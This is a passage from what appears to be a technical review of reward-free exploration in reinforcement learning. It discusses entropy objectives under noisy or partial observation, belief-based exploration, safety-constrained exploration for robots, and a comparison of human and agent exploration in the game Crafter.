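The variance falls as 1/N under both VarDE and even sampling, so VarDE improves on even sampling only by a constant factor. The analysis also assumes that the agent can sample any source at any time, while a robot has to travel to a state before it can try anything there. Luong and colleagues report consistent gains over existing methods in experiments on tree search, reinforcement learning and choosing between options, with the largest gains in very random environments.

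VarDE also relies on observed rewards, so an agent cannot use it in a reward-free phase, when nobody knows which estimates will influence the later decision. The agent can still account for noise by using the weighted objective in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*. With ρ = 2 and each weight set to a standard deviation, this objective gives the same five-to-one split between the doors.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

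*How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that searches unknown ground for an injured person. The robot sees through a camera and does not know its exact position. It can collect varied images by turning the camera in every direction, but it must move to cover the ground.

In a companion paper, *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (2024), the same researchers ask when an agent can maximise the entropy of its observations and still visit the true states evenly. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent with incomplete or noisy sensors.) Let S be the true state and X the observation. The chain rule for entropy leads to

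H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S).

The last term is the sensor noise, measured as the average entropy of the observations within a single state. If the sensor is reliable, varied observations can only come from varied states.

Suppose a robot moves between four rooms, and its sensor reports the right room 94% of the time and each wrong room 2% of the time. The entropy of this noise is 0.42 bits. If all four reports are equally common, the observation entropy is 2 bits, so the state entropy is at least 2 − 0.42 = 1.58 bits. A broken sensor that names a room at random also gives 2 bits of observation entropy, even if the robot never leaves one room. Its noise entropy is also 2 bits, so the lower bound on state entropy is zero.

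Even a noiseless sensor can omit most of the state. If each room has nine cells and the sensor reports only the room, the robot can reach the maximum observation entropy of 2 bits while neglecting most cells. Visiting all 36 cells equally often would give a state entropy of 5.17 bits.

The paper also gives a bound on how far state entropy can exceed observation entropy, based on the largest singular value of the table of observation probabilities, but this bound does not hold in general. If all 36 cells produce the same observation, the bound allows a gap of at most log 6, about 1.8 nats, but an agent that visits the cells evenly has a gap of log 36, about 3.6 nats. The proof gives the bound only in the limit where the agent is almost always in one state.

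When the sensor's error rates are known, Zamboni and colleagues subtract a penalty for unreliable observations from the entropy. They derive this penalty from the faulty bound, so the evidence for it is experimental. They tested it in grid worlds, with 16 runs per method. With a fairly accurate sensor, an agent that maximised observation entropy reached nearly the same state entropy as one that saw the true state. With a noisier sensor, the gap between the two was large, and the penalty did not close it. The penalty did help when some observations were nearly random and others nearly exact, because the agent could then seek out the reliable ones.

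### Exploring with beliefs

An agent can also combine its observations over time. *How to Explore with Belief* gives the agent a belief b(s), the probability that it is in state s given everything it has seen and done. After action a and observation o, the belief becomes

b′(s) ∝ O(o|s) Σ P(s|s′,a) b(s′),

where O(o|s) is the probability of observing o in state s, and the sum runs over the possible previous states s′. A robot that sees only a blank wall can in this way still work out roughly where it is from its earlier movements.

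At each step, the algorithm draws a state from the current belief. It trains the policy to maximise the entropy of the states drawn within an episode. The policy acts on the belief, which serves as a compact memory.

Maximizing the entropy of the agent's believed states can reward it for staying uncertain about where it is. If a robot cannot tell which of four rooms it is in, its believed states are spread over all four even if it never moves. Zamboni and colleagues call this hallucination. To counter it, they subtract ρ Σ H(bₜ) from the objective, where H(bₜ) is the entropy of the belief at step t and ρ is a chosen weight. The agent then scores well by visiting varied places while keeping its uncertainty about its location low.

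The experiments compared the objectives in grids of 25 and 36 cells, again with 16 runs each. With small sensor errors and reliable movements, all the objectives worked equally well. With noisier sensors, or sensors that reported only the room or the side of the grid, training on observation entropy led to much less even coverage, while the belief-based objectives still worked well. Adding the penalty always led to faster learning or a better final policy than using beliefs alone. Training on the true state entropy, which is possible in a simulator, was usually best.

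The researchers computed exact beliefs, then tested the effect of adding random errors to them. The version with the penalty was more robust to these errors. The experiments did not cover learning beliefs from experience, as a robot with a camera would have to do, and errors in learned beliefs may be harder to handle than random ones.

### Harmful and irreversible states

An agent that covers states evenly visits every state it can reach, including harmful ones. In the work on the four-legged Go2 robot, for example, the researchers had to discard steep tilts and penalise poor gaits.

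Resets can make the problem worse. Suppose one of 100 states is a pit that the robot cannot climb out of, and each episode lasts 100 steps. To visit all states evenly, the robot must spend an average of one step per episode in the pit, which it can do by falling in on the last step of every episode. In a simulator, the next reset undoes the fall, but a real robot might break.

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, add a safety limit to the objective. Each unsafe step has a cost, and the agent maximises state entropy while keeping the expected total cost of an episode at or below a threshold. Their algorithm, constrained entropy maximisation, builds on MEPOL. After each batch of episodes, it adjusts a safety weight ω:

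ω ← max(0, ω + λ(average cost − threshold)).

Here λ is a step size. The method then changes the policy to raise the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate minus ω times the cost. ω rises when the cost exceeds the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the cost is below the limit, which lets the agent explore more freely.

The experiments compared constrained entropy maximisation with MEPOL and two safe versions of soft actor-critic. They used five simulated tasks with ten runs each, including one where a car had to avoid moving obstacles. MEPOL explored widely, but it covered dangerous areas too and broke the safety limit. The safe versions of soft actor-critic stayed within the limit but explored too cautiously, especially in the harder tasks. Only constrained entropy maximisation ended up both exploring widely and meeting the safety limit.

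How much coverage an agent loses by avoiding dangerous states depends mainly on where those states are. If 10 of 100 freely reachable cells are dangerous, avoiding them lowers the maximum entropy from 6.64 to 6.49 bits. If the dangerous cells also block the only way to half of the environment, the loss is at least 1 bit, and the agent learns nothing about that half.

A small loss of entropy can still matter for offline learning. A safe explorer's data omits the actions that end in accidents, so an offline learner may overestimate their value. Anyone who uses such data should therefore tell the learner which states are dangerous, or keep its policy close to the recorded actions.

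The limit applies to the expected cost, so it does not rule out rare disasters. If the limit is an average of 10 unsafe steps per episode, an agent can meet it with nine safe episodes and one that has 100 unsafe steps. The agent can also exceed the limit while it is still learning. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, therefore train a guide policy to explore in a controlled environment where accidents are permitted. When the real task begins, a new policy stays close to the guide until it is reliable enough to act by itself.

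Yang and Spaan used this method to compare guides on two tasks. With MEPOL as the guide, the agent soon earned high rewards but was not clearly safer than one that learned from scratch. With a very cautious guide, it stayed safe but earned less than the agent without a guide. The guide trained with constrained entropy maximisation led to high rewards quickly and kept the agent safe during training. The comparison is somewhat uneven because MEPOL's guide, unlike the others, could not take over in dangerous situations.

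*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) shows how to maximise entropy over state–action pairs under any smooth convex constraint, assuming only that some policy satisfies it. The constraint can be a cost budget or a maximum KL divergence from an expert's behaviour. A KL constraint might have kept ExORL's explorers from moving the Jaco arm out of its workspace.

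### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

People also explore without being given a reward, so their behaviour offers another way to judge the objective. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared children, adults and artificial agents in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive.

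In the version that the researchers released in 2025, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, 26 children and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them what to aim for, and the game showed no score. The researchers measured progress by the achievements each player unlocked, such as making a pickaxe, and related it to three quantities:

- Entropy was the Shannon entropy of the states the player had visited.
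- Information gain measured how new the player's transitions were. Each repetition of a transition counted for less than the one before.
- Empowerment measured how much control the player's actions gave over what happened next. If four actions lead to four different results, the empowerment of that state is 2 bits. If none of them changes anything, it is zero.

Among both children and adults, players with higher entropy and higher empowerment made more progress. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking varied states is most useful early on, and that gaining control matters more once the player has seen most of what is easy to reach.

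The result for information gain changed between versions. The 2023 workshop abstract, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that entropy, empowerment and information gain all correlated positively with progress. The 2025 version found no positive correlation for information gain, and the 2026 journal article again reports one, though a weaker one among children. The findings for entropy and empowerment did not change.

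The human results are correlational, so they do not show that seeking varied states causes progress. Progress could easily be raising entropy instead, because the researchers defined a state partly by what the player was carrying, so making a new tool creates new states. They also summed empowerment over all states, which favours players who have seen more of them. Experience may have mattered too, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before.

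The agents provide little evidence about what happens when entropy is optimised well. APT, trained for a million steps with 13 random seeds, had lower entropy than the other trained agents, including one rewarded for achievements. This may be partly because APT measured distances in its own learned representation, while the researchers counted what the player faced and carried. Their count also left out movement, which could account for much of an agent's exploration.

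Lidayan and colleagues propose using entropy to guide exploration early on and empowerment later, but they did not train an agent this way. Empowerment would not fix every failure of state entropy. On the alarm machine, the empowerment objective that Viteri and colleagues analyse leads the agent to keep control of the display and skip the inspection.
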